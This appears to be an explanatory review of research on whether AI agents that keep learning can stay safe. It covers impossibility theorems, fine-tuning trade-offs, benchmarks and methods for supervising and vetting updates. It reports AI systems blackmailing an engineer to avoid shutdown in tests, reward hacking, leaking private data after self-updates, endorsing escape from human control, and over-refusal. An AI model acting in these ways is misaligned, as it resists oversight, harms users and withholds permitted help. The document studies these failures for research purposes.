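A further problem is that Wang and colleagues measure safety by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π* and the agents' outputs, which becomes infinite if the agents stop producing even one of the outputs that π* includes. A society that gave the same harmless answer to everything would therefore count as infinitely unsafe. They call this case a collapse within the safe set, which fairly describes a loss of variety but does not describe harm.

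Their main theorem is weaker than the claim in their abstract. They derive "systematic decay pressure" on safe behaviours that have already become rare, and a corollary adds that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety. Neither result rules out a society that has all three properties. Such a society could, for example, use a safety filter, frozen from the start, to remove every unsafe text before the agents retrain. This would work only if the filter still recognised unsafe texts after the agents had learned new ways of writing, which is an empirical question.

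### The experiment and the social network

Wang and colleagues also ran 20 rounds of self-evolution with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a language model of about eight billion parameters. In one version, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, the agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using text optimised to break their safety training, and had another model rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. They also gave the agents 817 questions that test truthfulness.

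The average harm score in the reinforcement-learning version rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and the attacks succeeded more often. The memory version's resistance to the attacks declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more. The attacks were already working before any self-evolution, since the scores started well above 1.

Both versions were isolated, and the experiment had no comparison group that received outside correction or went through the rounds without learning. It shows that safety fell in two isolated systems, but it can't show that isolation was the cause. Supervised agents might have declined just as much after training on the same kind of task. The paper proposes outside reviewers, periodic resets and fresh outside data as remedies but doesn't test them.

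*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, supplies one of the missing comparisons, between agents that have evolved and agents that have not. Safety failures occurred only after self-evolution in 514 test cases, and only in agents that had not evolved in 242. This suggests that self-evolution affects safety, but it doesn't settle what role isolation plays.

The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In one case, agents adopted and elaborated an invented lobster religion called "Crustafarianism". In others, they encouraged a call to free AI from human control, added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, and joked along with a post that leaked an access key. One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same praise for the poster's software architecture, and several began developing a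 compact symbolic language.

People intervened in Moltbook, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed system without human intervention. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents that woke on a regular schedule from those that people seemed to be prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, but other findings support the same conclusion. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that a flaw let people post as any agent.

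*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how even the agents that ran by themselves followed personalities and posting rules that people had written for them. The Moltbook cases are also single discussions. They don't compare the same agents before and after many rounds of learning, so they would be weak evidence of gradual decline even if the site had been isolated.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats the trilemma as a design constraint "rather than a universal empirical law". It recommends testing for drift with ordinary, non-hostile tasks and a fixed set of safety questions, while recording which updates the system chose and which it rejected. Such a test could separate the effects of learning from those of an attack, which the Qwen3-8B experiment mixes together.

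### Can a safety rule inside a program be permanent?

If a gate is part of the system it guards, the system might rewrite the gate. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no safety rule inside a program that can rewrite all of itself is guaranteed to last.

Zhang and colleagues study programs that can read their own complete source code. Such a program simulates itself for a limited time, evaluates the result and then writes a successor, which runs next. By their completeness theorem, a program of this kind can reach any other program in a finite number of rewrites, so for any safety rule, some sequence of rewrites removes it. An internal evaluator that vetoes such rewrites doesn't help, because the evaluator is also code and can be removed the same way. They conclude that a permanent rule has to be outside the program, where the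 program can't change it.

The proof shows what a program could become, but this doesn't establish what it will become. By the paper's own definition, a program's current evaluator and editing rule determine its successor, yet the proof reaches an arbitrary target by replacing them with an evaluator that accepts everything and an editing rule chosen for that target. A program whose editing rule copies its code unchanged has only itself as a successor, so it never reaches any other program.

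A less trivial program could keep a safety rule while changing many other parts of itself. Suppose its editing rule discards every edit that would alter the safety rule, the editing rule itself or the order in which the two run. Each successor then inherits all three unchanged and discards the same edits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator restricts which rewrites a program makes. Their theorem shows that no part of the code is protected just because it is there, but not that every internal rule will eventually disappear.

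Making the rule permanent in this example means that the program can no longer rewrite everything. A designer cannot fully recover that freedom by allowing every edit that preserves the rule's effect, even if it changes the rule's text, because recognising all such edits is impossible in general. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for performance using Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide every question about what arbitrary programs do. To avoid ever accepting a harmful edit, the internal guard must therefore reject some harmless ones. Moser and colleagues found the same for gates outside the program.

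Putting the rule outside the program still has practical value, because a hardware fault or a mistake in the guard could break the chain of unchanged copies, and a person with a veto might notice. But an outside rule isn't inherently more permanent, since it lasts only as long as the program can't influence the people or machines that enforce it. Zhang and colleagues also find no evidence that today's language models can read and rewrite themselves completely. An agent that edits its own tools and instructions but not its language model's weights falls outside the theorem, and its designers can still place a rule where the agent can't write.

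## Theorems about helpfulness, harmlessness and verifying alignment

Even an AI system that never rewrites itself may have to trade one desirable property for another. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that making a chatbot less harmful can make it less helpful. It compares this to how making linear controllers robust lowers their average performance, and describes such trade-offs as poorly understood.

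Several later papers claim that alignment, meaning that a system does what people intend, involves unavoidable tradeoffs. The claims differ in strength. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) presents an "alignment trilemma" as an impossibility result, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the same name for a checklist of three goals that a single method might improve together. Most of the theorems below don't distinguish between learning systems and fixed ones. Adaptivity matters mainly when testing a system that keeps changing, or when fine-tuning a model without making it less safe.

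### Advice that an attacker can read

Someone who asks a chatbot how a colleague might try to upset them may want to prepare, or may be planning to upset a colleague. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI that can't tell these two people apart could still give advice that helps only the honest one. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a single game in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and both can read the AI's advice.

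Suppose the defender can guard one of two sites. A successful attack costs the defender 3 at site A and 1 at site B, and an attack on a guarded site costs nothing. The defender's safest plan is to guard A with probability 3/4, because the expected loss is then 0.75 whichever site the attacker chooses. An attacker who reads this plan can work out the matching one by finding the probability q of attacking A that makes the defender's two options equally costly:

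1 − q = 3q, so q = 1/4.

Either player could do this unaided with two sites, but with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones belong in the plan. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the players can solve linear equations, which parallel computers do very quickly, but not linear programming problems, which seem to need many steps in sequence. In almost every such game, the attacker can tell from the defender's plan which attacks are worth using, and then has only linear equations left to solve.

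It follows that these three properties can't all hold: the advice lets the defender find the best plan in every game, the attacker can't find the matching plan in at least one game, and both players get the same advice. Any two are possible if linear programming is the harder problem, which computer scientists believe but haven't proved.

The harm in this theorem can be slight. In the example, if the defender follows the advice, an attacker using the calculated plan causes an expected loss of 0.75, the same as by attacking A every time. The plan helps the attacker only against defenders who ignore the advice. The theorem doesn't determine how much harm the AI could prevent by being slightly less helpful.

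### Information that helps only the defender

The AI may know facts about the world that neither player knows. Suppose two players are looking for treasure in one of two places. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, the defender's average share rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but if the AI tells both players, each still gets 1/2 on average.

In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, selective publication works as well as private advice. The game has four equally likely states. In two of them the defender's choice alone decides who wins, and in the other two the attacker's does. Without advice, each side wins half the time. Publishing the state every time leaves these odds unchanged, because each side then wins whenever its own choice decides the outcome. But if the AI publishes only the states in which the defender's choice matters, the defender wins all of those and half of the rest,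 or 3/4 overall. Helpfulness and harmlessness therefore don't conflict in this game, even though the attacker reads everything the AI publishes.

A helpful AI can also hurt the player it is helping when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI truthfully announces that the defender is strong whenever this would deter an attack. Attackers then take silence as a sign of weakness. In one game, this lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. The AI could avoid this loss by committing in advance to stay silent.

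The players meet only once in all these games, so the AI cannot learn from repeated interactions. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that with such interactions an AI could learn to recognise attackers, for example by asking questions that honest users could easily answer. An attacker might behave well for several rounds to get better advice later, but adaptation would ease the conflict to the extent that the method worked. They also cite a 2023 result by Wolf and colleagues that reducing an undesirable behaviour in a language model without eliminating it leaves the model vulnerable to hostile prompts.

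### No program can certify every AI system

Other theorems concern whether anyone can check that a system is aligned. No program can decide, for every AI system, whether it will ever produce a harmful output. For any program Q, we can build an AI that runs Q silently and then prints something harmful. This AI is harmless exactly when Q never stops, so a program that could check every AI could also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

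This applies equally to programs that learn and programs that never do. It concerns only checkers that must always give a correct yes or no, so it doesn't rule out cautious checkers that, like safety gates, reject some harmless systems.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the argument but reply that it covers arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose which programs to build. Engineers can start from parts that provably have the desired property and combine them in ways that preserve it. An ordinary neural network, for example, does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always finishes. In principle someone could check every input, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs of just 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text.

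Their more practical proposal is an output filter. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the guarantee holds however much the model adapts through retraining, provided that training can't alter the filter and that the model always finishes. The substitutes may, however, be useless as answers.

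Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. The question about the upsetting colleague has the same wording whoever asks it, so a judge given only the text can't treat the two askers differently. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), adds that putting a model in an agent's loop can break the guarantee, because the loop may never end and the judge has approved only single outputs. Limiting the number of steps makes the agent's safety decidable again, but the agent may still be unsafe.

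### Does a safety certificate expire when the system changes?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a system that can modify itself may become something the original proof didn't cover. The paper concludes that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. If this were correct, adaptivity and guaranteed safety would be incompatible.

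The underlying theorem is narrower. For certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether one modification changes its status as safe or unsafe. The conclusion concerns a different problem, in which the program is already known to be safe. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification deletes every answer except the one for input 0. A safe program then always becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can decide whether the program was safe before the modification.

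The theorem also assumes that the modification rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, but a designer can choose a rule that never does this. For example, the model behind Melo and colleagues' filter could keep changing forever without its outputs failing the judge's test.

### A truthful system and a question about itself

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, a system can't be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

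The simplest version of the proof assumes a system A that always finishes. A program G runs A on the question of whether G always stops. If A outputs yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A safe system can't output yes, because that answer would be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof that G stops, but A can never output the correct answer.

This doesn't show that people reason better than machines. Someone could build a similar program around a person's answers, and that person would be stuck in the same way. A second AI that trusted A could also solve the problem. Learning doesn't cause the limitation or remove it. Panigrahy and Sharan note that engineers could retrain A to recognise G, but the new system would have its own version of G.

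They also prove a version for finite times. For any time limit T, some program provably runs for longer than T steps, but A needs almost T steps to give that answer. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on infinite running times, although the problems still refer to A itself. A later version of the paper replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". These terms fit the result better, since a system that never makes a false claim could still give accurate instructions for building a weapon.

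### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes a much broader claim, that machine learning can't produce highly capable systems that are also safe. Yao's central argument is that engineers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for good behaviour, yet teaching a system to be safe takes examples covering all of those rules, which only someone who already knew them could supply. However, people can often judge examples without being able to state the rule they follow, and a learner can generalise from an incomplete set of examples.

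Yao offers five groups of theorems as confirmation, and the first is geometric. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Yao argues that the safe points have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper takes up no area. A randomly chosen point would then almost never be safe, and a typical training path would miss the safe points too.

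Most of this conclusion comes from the assumptions. The theorem about training paths takes as an axiom that the safe set is too thin for a typical path to hit. A theorem about learning from finite data assumes that the safe policies have zero probability before training begins.

Yao tries to prove that the set of safe networks has measure zero for one type of network, but the proof fails. The proof defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, then claims that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below the required margin. Suppose the required margin is 0.1, the network's margin is 0.3, and the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of change in the weights. Every change smaller than 0.02 then leaves the network safe, so it is surrounded by a ball of safe networks, which has positive volume. Scrivens's gate relies on a ball of this kind.

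Yao's simulation also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Safe policies were rare in this test, but random search would find one in an average of about 270 attempts.

A separate counting argument assumes that only one of a system's possible behaviours is safe. For functions that give a yes or no to each of 16 inputs, this makes one in 65,536 safe. If safety required a particular answer to only one input, half of them would be safe. Even if safe functions were rare, training wouldn't necessarily fail, because it doesn't choose functions at random. Functions that recognise handwritten digits are also extremely rare, and training finds them easily.

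Yao's proof that verification is hard in the worst case is more conventional. A policy can encode any logical formula so that the policy is safe only if the formula is true for every input, and no known method checks all such formulas efficiently. Engineers can still design policies that are easier to check. Yao also claims that training for capability generally works against safety. This claim is the most relevant to adaptivity, but Yao supports it with only two sentences of informal argument.

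### Three million trials

Yao is on firmer ground about rare disasters. If a disaster happens once in a million trials, a million trials have only a 63% chance of including one. Showing that disasters are rarer than that takes longer still. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, which requires

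n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure during the test raises the middle figure to about 4.7 million. The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when users are hostile. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues, alignment researchers need evidence that a system won't behave dangerously even under conditions the evaluation didn't include.

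Frequent updates weaken the safety assurance that testing can give a learning system, by an amount that can be calculated. Trials of an old version don't by themselves show anything about the new one, so testing must start again after each update. With N trials and k updates a day, testing can rule out failure rates only down to about 3k/N for each version, a limit that rises in proportion to how often the system changes. At three million trials a day, the limit is one in a million with one update a day and one in 100,000 with ten. These limits hold with statistical confidence and are not guarantees.

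This exchange rate holds only when trials are the sole evidence. Suppose engineers know that a type of failure happens only on ice, and that one trip in 10,000 is icy. To show that this failure occurs on fewer than one in a million trips overall, they need to show that it occurs on fewer than one in 100 icy trips, which takes 299 failure-free trips on ice. Similarly, if engineers prove that an update can't affect the brakes, they can still rely on earlier brake tests.

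### Safety and capability in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so theorems about it come closer to describing a trade-off between adaptivity and safety, at least for systems that keep training after deployment. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to protect a model's safety while it learns a new task.

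The first is to mix safety examples into the training data and give them a weight λ. A larger λ keeps the model closer to the safety examples but may interfere with the new task. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of capability is at most

λ × (disagreement between the two sets of examples on the prompts they share).

If a question is refused in the safety data and answered in the task data, one model can't match both. If the two sets share no prompts, the bound is zero, and a flexible enough model can learn both perfectly. The designer can then raise λ without reducing capability.

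The second method limits how far the weights may move. If they stay within a distance ε of the original model, the safety loss rises by at most Lε, where L is the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights. Allowing ten times as much movement makes this guarantee at least ten times looser. But this is only an upper bound, so a model whose weights move a long way may remain just as safe. Despite the paper's title, all four of its theorems are upper bounds of this kind.

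Chen and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory, but they used a general set of instructions, including summarising and reasoning tasks, in place of safety data. The results therefore show how learning one set of examples affects performance on another, but they don't show whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Proving that training on a new task must reduce a model's safety requires a lower bound on the damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives one under three conditions: the model's safety depends strongly on a few directions in the space of weights, the new task does not push the weights in those directions at first, and the curvature of the task's loss later bends the training path towards them. Movement in these directions then grows like t², where t is training time, and the damage grows like the square of that movement. Early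 in training, the damage is therefore at least proportional to t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies this minimum by 16.

The third condition requires the path to turn in a harmful direction, so the theorem shows how quickly safety falls when this happens, not that it happens for every task. It also describes ordinary training, in which nothing corrects the drift. *OrthAlign* (2025) confines updates to directions that barely affect safety, and shows that the total drift stays bounded if the steps and the remaining curvature are small. Springer and colleagues argue that such methods fail because they ignore curvature, so the disagreement is largely about how much curvature real models have. Measurements suggest that this varies between models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), one protective method consistently made Llama models safer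 but less capable, while Qwen models didn't follow this pattern.

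## Experiments on language models that keep learning

Researchers saw fine-tuning weaken safety in experiments before anyone tried to prove theorems about it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some of the new training sets contained only harmless instructions with helpful answers, yet the models trained on them refused fewer harmful requests. Companies fine-tune models in much the same way to adapt them to their own business, without intending to make them less safe.

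One likely reason is that every example in such a dataset shows an assistant doing what the user asks, so the training never rewards a refusal. If so, mixing in safety examples could avoid the loss, under the conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem in the previous section.

*SEABench* cites earlier work on other useful changes with harmful side effects. Fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it reveal private information in the wrong context. Steering a model's internal activity towards an unrelated goal can make the model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

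### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave people when it was asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

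This comparison counts against any simple law relating how much a model learns to how much safety it loses. Both versions of the training taught the model to write insecure code, but only one made it broadly misaligned. The main difference was what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

Safety training can also reduce capability. Huang and colleagues (2025) described a "safety tax" in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Training these models to refuse harmful requests made them safer but less accurate on reasoning problems. Later that year, Xue and Mirzasoleiman reported that the tax largely disappeared when they restricted the safety training to a low-rank update, which changes the weights in only a few independent directions. This observed trade-off therefore depends at least partly on the training method.

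Later training doesn't always change safety much. A team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of the Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches by example, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team hadn't expected this, and warned that it might not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

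### Safety training that carries over

If narrow training can make a model behave worse in unrelated situations, it might also make it behave better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Earlier versions had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

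| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists similar temptations and explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on roughly 10,000 examples of an AI resisting nearly the same temptation had surprisingly little effect. Training worked much better when the AI in the examples also reasoned about ethics. To get these examples, the researchers added instructions about honesty and respect for rules while generating the answers, then removed the instructions before training.

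In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so they resemble the tests much less than text about the AI's own temptations does. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much of that text, and the resulting model did best in a broader automated audit. Answer quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

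Training on situations close to the tests also made the tests less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

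Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment in which models read documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model worse in tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

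These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found both outcomes in one study. Training on 85 million tokens of temptations improved results on the tests but not on the wider audit, while training on 3 million tokens of advice improved both. Their later reinforcement learning also used tasks designed to make the model harmless, whereas OpenAI's trained reasoning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different statements of intended behaviour, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values. How far safety training carries over therefore depends heavily on what the model learns before and after it.

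Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't guarantee safety. Their main tests measured alignment rather than ability, so they don't show whether the extra training reduced ability. They do show that further training can improve safety well beyond the situations it covers, which would be hard to explain if every change to a model used up part of a fixed stock of safety.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

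In the experiments above, people chose the training data and decided when to stop training. A self-evolving agent makes many of these choices itself while people are using it. *SEABench* tests such agents as personal assistants to a fictional user. The assistant can read 89 files covering the user's email, calendar, finances, health and so on. Its model's weights stay frozen, but depending on the experiment, it can rewrite its operating instructions, the way it handles memory, or its tools.

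A rule that helps with one task may cause harm in another. An assistant might properly combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record to help a user prepare for a medical appointment. If it then saves a general rule to include every related record, it may later send health details to the user's employer. This can happen even if the feedback that led to the rule was reasonable and nobody attacked the system.

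The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks. In each one, the agent works through five ordinary tasks, gets feedback on whether it completed them and may update itself. It then takes five safety tests with updates switched off. A paired agent, which starts from the same model but never updates itself, takes the same tests. The researchers ran every sequence with three language models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, for 720 safety tests in all.

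| | Agents that had not evolved | Agents that had evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 257 of 720 (35.7%) | 340 of 720 (47.2%) |
| Violated a safety requirement | 0 of 720 | 316 of 720 (43.9%) |

The second row is much less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers searched for these failures. They began with twelve candidate safety tests per sequence and kept five that the non-evolving agent passed. A program then reworded each test up to five times to find a version in which the evolved agent failed and the non-evolving agent stayed safe. The zero therefore results from this selection. The figures show that self-evolution can cause such failures, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

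A fairer comparison includes every version of every test that the search tried. Across all of these, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the others failed 833 (24%). Even this gap probably overstates the effect, because the search aimed for tests that only the evolved agents would fail. Another limitation is that a language model judged all the outcomes.

The researchers made sure that every safety test had a safe solution, so an agent never had to break a safety requirement to finish its task. Evolved agents could therefore in principle have kept the whole gain in completed tasks without any safety failures. In one of the nine combinations of model and update type, Kimi K2.5 rewriting its tools, the completion rate fell by 12.5 percentage points and the evolved agent still had safety failures that its counterpart did not. An agent can evidently lose both capability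 and safety at once, which would be impossible if the two had a fixed total.

Agents that rewrote their tools failed 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for those that rewrote their instructions and 37% for those that changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to, when it should have hidden them by default. Rewritten instructions often failed because a new rule containing "always" took priority over an older safety rule. Agents that changed their memory usually failed because they kept a fact but lost the conditions under which it applied.

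*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* gives a general explanation for such failures. An agent keeps updates that worked in the settings where it tried them, but that success is no evidence that the updates are safe in other settings. The survey presents this as a possible cause of gradual drift, "not a claim that utility and safety are necessarily opposed".

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

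Shao and colleagues (2026) called this kind of decline misevolution and found it in agents that improve themselves in several ways, including by retraining their weights, writing their own tools or accumulating memories. For example, an agent that handles complaints might remember that refunds earn high ratings and start giving refunds to people who don't deserve them. This would be reward hacking, or earning the reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. According to *SEABench*, Shao and colleagues compared average safety before and after self-improvement but didn't trace individual failures to particular updates, which is why the benchmark uses paired agents.

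Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. Adding memories of refusals slowed the decline, but the agent then refused requests it should have accepted. An agent with a fixed ability to recognise harmful requests probably has to trade usefulness for safety in this way. Making it more likely to refuse any request has the same effect as raising the threshold of Scrivens's safety gate. An agent that got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones could accept fewer of the former and also refuse fewer of the latter.

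### Supervision from outside

Wang and colleagues' experiment on isolated agents, described earlier, had no comparison group that received outside correction. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a group. It used two existing systems, AZR and R-Zero, in which a language model invents problems, tries to solve them and retrains itself on the results. A second language model outside this loop commented on the problems, reasoning, answers and outcomes without giving the solution. A summary of its comments went into the instructions for the next round.

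Each cell in the table gives three percentages, for the original model, that model after self-training, and that model after self-training with supervision. Lower is better only for successful attacks.

| System and model size | Mathematics | Successful attacks | Resistance to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZR, 3 billion (coding model) | 18.8 → 26.5 → 26.0 | 15.6 → 24.1 → 22.5 | 53.7 → 58.5 → 58.5 |
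| AZR, 7 billion | 37.0 → 41.5 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 19.7 → 19.1 | 56.1 → 36.6 → 46.3 |
| AZR, 7 billion (coding model) | 23.9 → 39.1 → 37.5 | 18.2 → 21.1 → 16.2 | 58.5 → 53.7 → 61.0 |
| AZR, 14 billion (coding model) | 20.2 → 43.0 → 43.4 | 13.7 → 15.6 → 13.9 | 73.2 → 65.9 → 70.7 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion | 32.6 → 39.1 → 37.3 | 20.1 → 16.0 → 10.0 | 56.1 → 29.3 → 53.7 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion | 39.2 → 44.7 → 44.9 | 19.2 → 12.8 → 7.9 | 61.0 → 34.1 → 73.2 |

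Self-training without supervision raised the mathematics scores of all six models, but its effect on safety depended on the measure. Attacks became more successful against three models and less successful against the other three, while resistance to reward hacking fell in five. In the largest R-Zero model, the success rate of attacks fell by a third, but resistance to reward hacking also fell by nearly half. Combining the two measures into a total loss of safety would require deciding how many successful attacks equal one reward hack.

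With supervision, attacks succeeded less often against all six models than after self-training alone, and resistance to reward hacking improved or stayed the same. Mathematics scores rose or fell by less than two points. By these tests, the largest R-Zero model ended up both safer and more capable than the original, after changing a great deal. It improved on all three measures in the table, and its coding score rose from 61.2 to 64.6.

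A weakness of that example is that the R-Zero models had less safety training to lose, because they started as base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The AZR models started as finished assistants, and three of the four became easier to attack after unsupervised self-training. Supervision completely reversed this in only one of those three. Also, every resistance score in the table is a multiple of 1/41, which suggests that the test has only 41 cases and that the smaller differences reflect just one or two of them.

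Shi and colleagues also tried giving the models fixed written advice instead of a supervisor that responded to their work. In the largest R-Zero model, this raised resistance to reward hacking from 34.1% to 43.9%, compared with 73.2% under supervision. Much of the benefit of supervision therefore came from feedback on what the model was doing. More frequent reviews had diminishing returns. The most useful comments were about outcomes, after the system had run the model's code.

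### Checking an update before keeping it

In *DoppelVet*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to catch harmful updates before an agent saves them. A supervisor that only comments on the agent's work can leave the agent free to adopt a bad update.

If two updates give a checker the same readings, it must treat them the same way, even if only one is safe. In one simulated world, an agent has to reach its destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Duan and colleagues found four updates after which the agent reached the destination in five steps and earned a reward of 50. After two of these updates, the agent knocked the sushi off course, and after the other two it left the sushi alone. A checker that reads only the reward and the number of steps could not separate the safe updates from the unsafe ones, however it was adjusted.

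The limit holds for a given set of readings, so a designer can avoid it by collecting more information. DoppelVet does this by first searching for an alternative update that gives the same readings as the proposed one but leads to visibly different behaviour. It then runs both updates from the same starting point, and a language model compares the two records and judges whether the proposed update is riskier. The model does this twice, reversing the order the second time, because language models can favour whichever option they see first. If the search finds no suitable alternative, the system leaves the agent unchanged.

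Duan and colleagues tested the method with nine language models as judges. They measured the probability that a judge would rate a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would give 50%. In the simulated worlds, comparison raised this probability from 76% to 94% on average. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 5, already scored 99.4% when rating each update alone, so comparison added almost nothing.

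These figures can be expressed in the terms of Scrivens's theorem about safety gates. If the risk scores followed bell curves of equal width, probabilities of 76% and 94% would correspond to separations of about 1.0 and 2.2 standard deviations between safe and harmful updates. With a total risk budget of 1, DoppelVet would then raise the maximum number of approvals that any gate could give to a million safe proposals from about 90 to about 5,300, though the theorem's limit would still apply.

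The researchers then let 464 programs update themselves ten times in a row.

| Method of approving updates | Runs that accepted a harmful update | Runs in which safety declined at some point |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original check | 47.4% | 30.4% |
| A language model judging each update alone | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Four critics judging each update alone | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| DoppelVet | 0.9% | 0.4% |

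DoppelVet kept 89.6% of the safe updates, more than any of the other language-model checks, so it didn't get the low figures in the last row by rejecting everything. It also accepted the fewest harmful updates of these methods, which is the opposite of what we would expect if safety and adaptivity traded off at a fixed rate. However, it needs more computation, because the system has to run each possible alternative in every test situation.

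The results were weaker for agents that answered customers of a simulated shop and airline. Agents with memories chosen by DoppelVet broke a rule in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 under the original check, and safely completed 113 tasks instead of 109. Searching for alternatives is also harder here, because nobody can list every possible memory as one can list every short program. DoppelVet may also select between two updates that are both dangerous.

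Preventing a bad update is probably easier than undoing one. If an agent saves a misleading memory and later builds a rule and a tool on it, deleting the memory leaves the rule and tool in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which covers 683 papers, found little evidence on whether anyone can remove everything derived from a bad update, or on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

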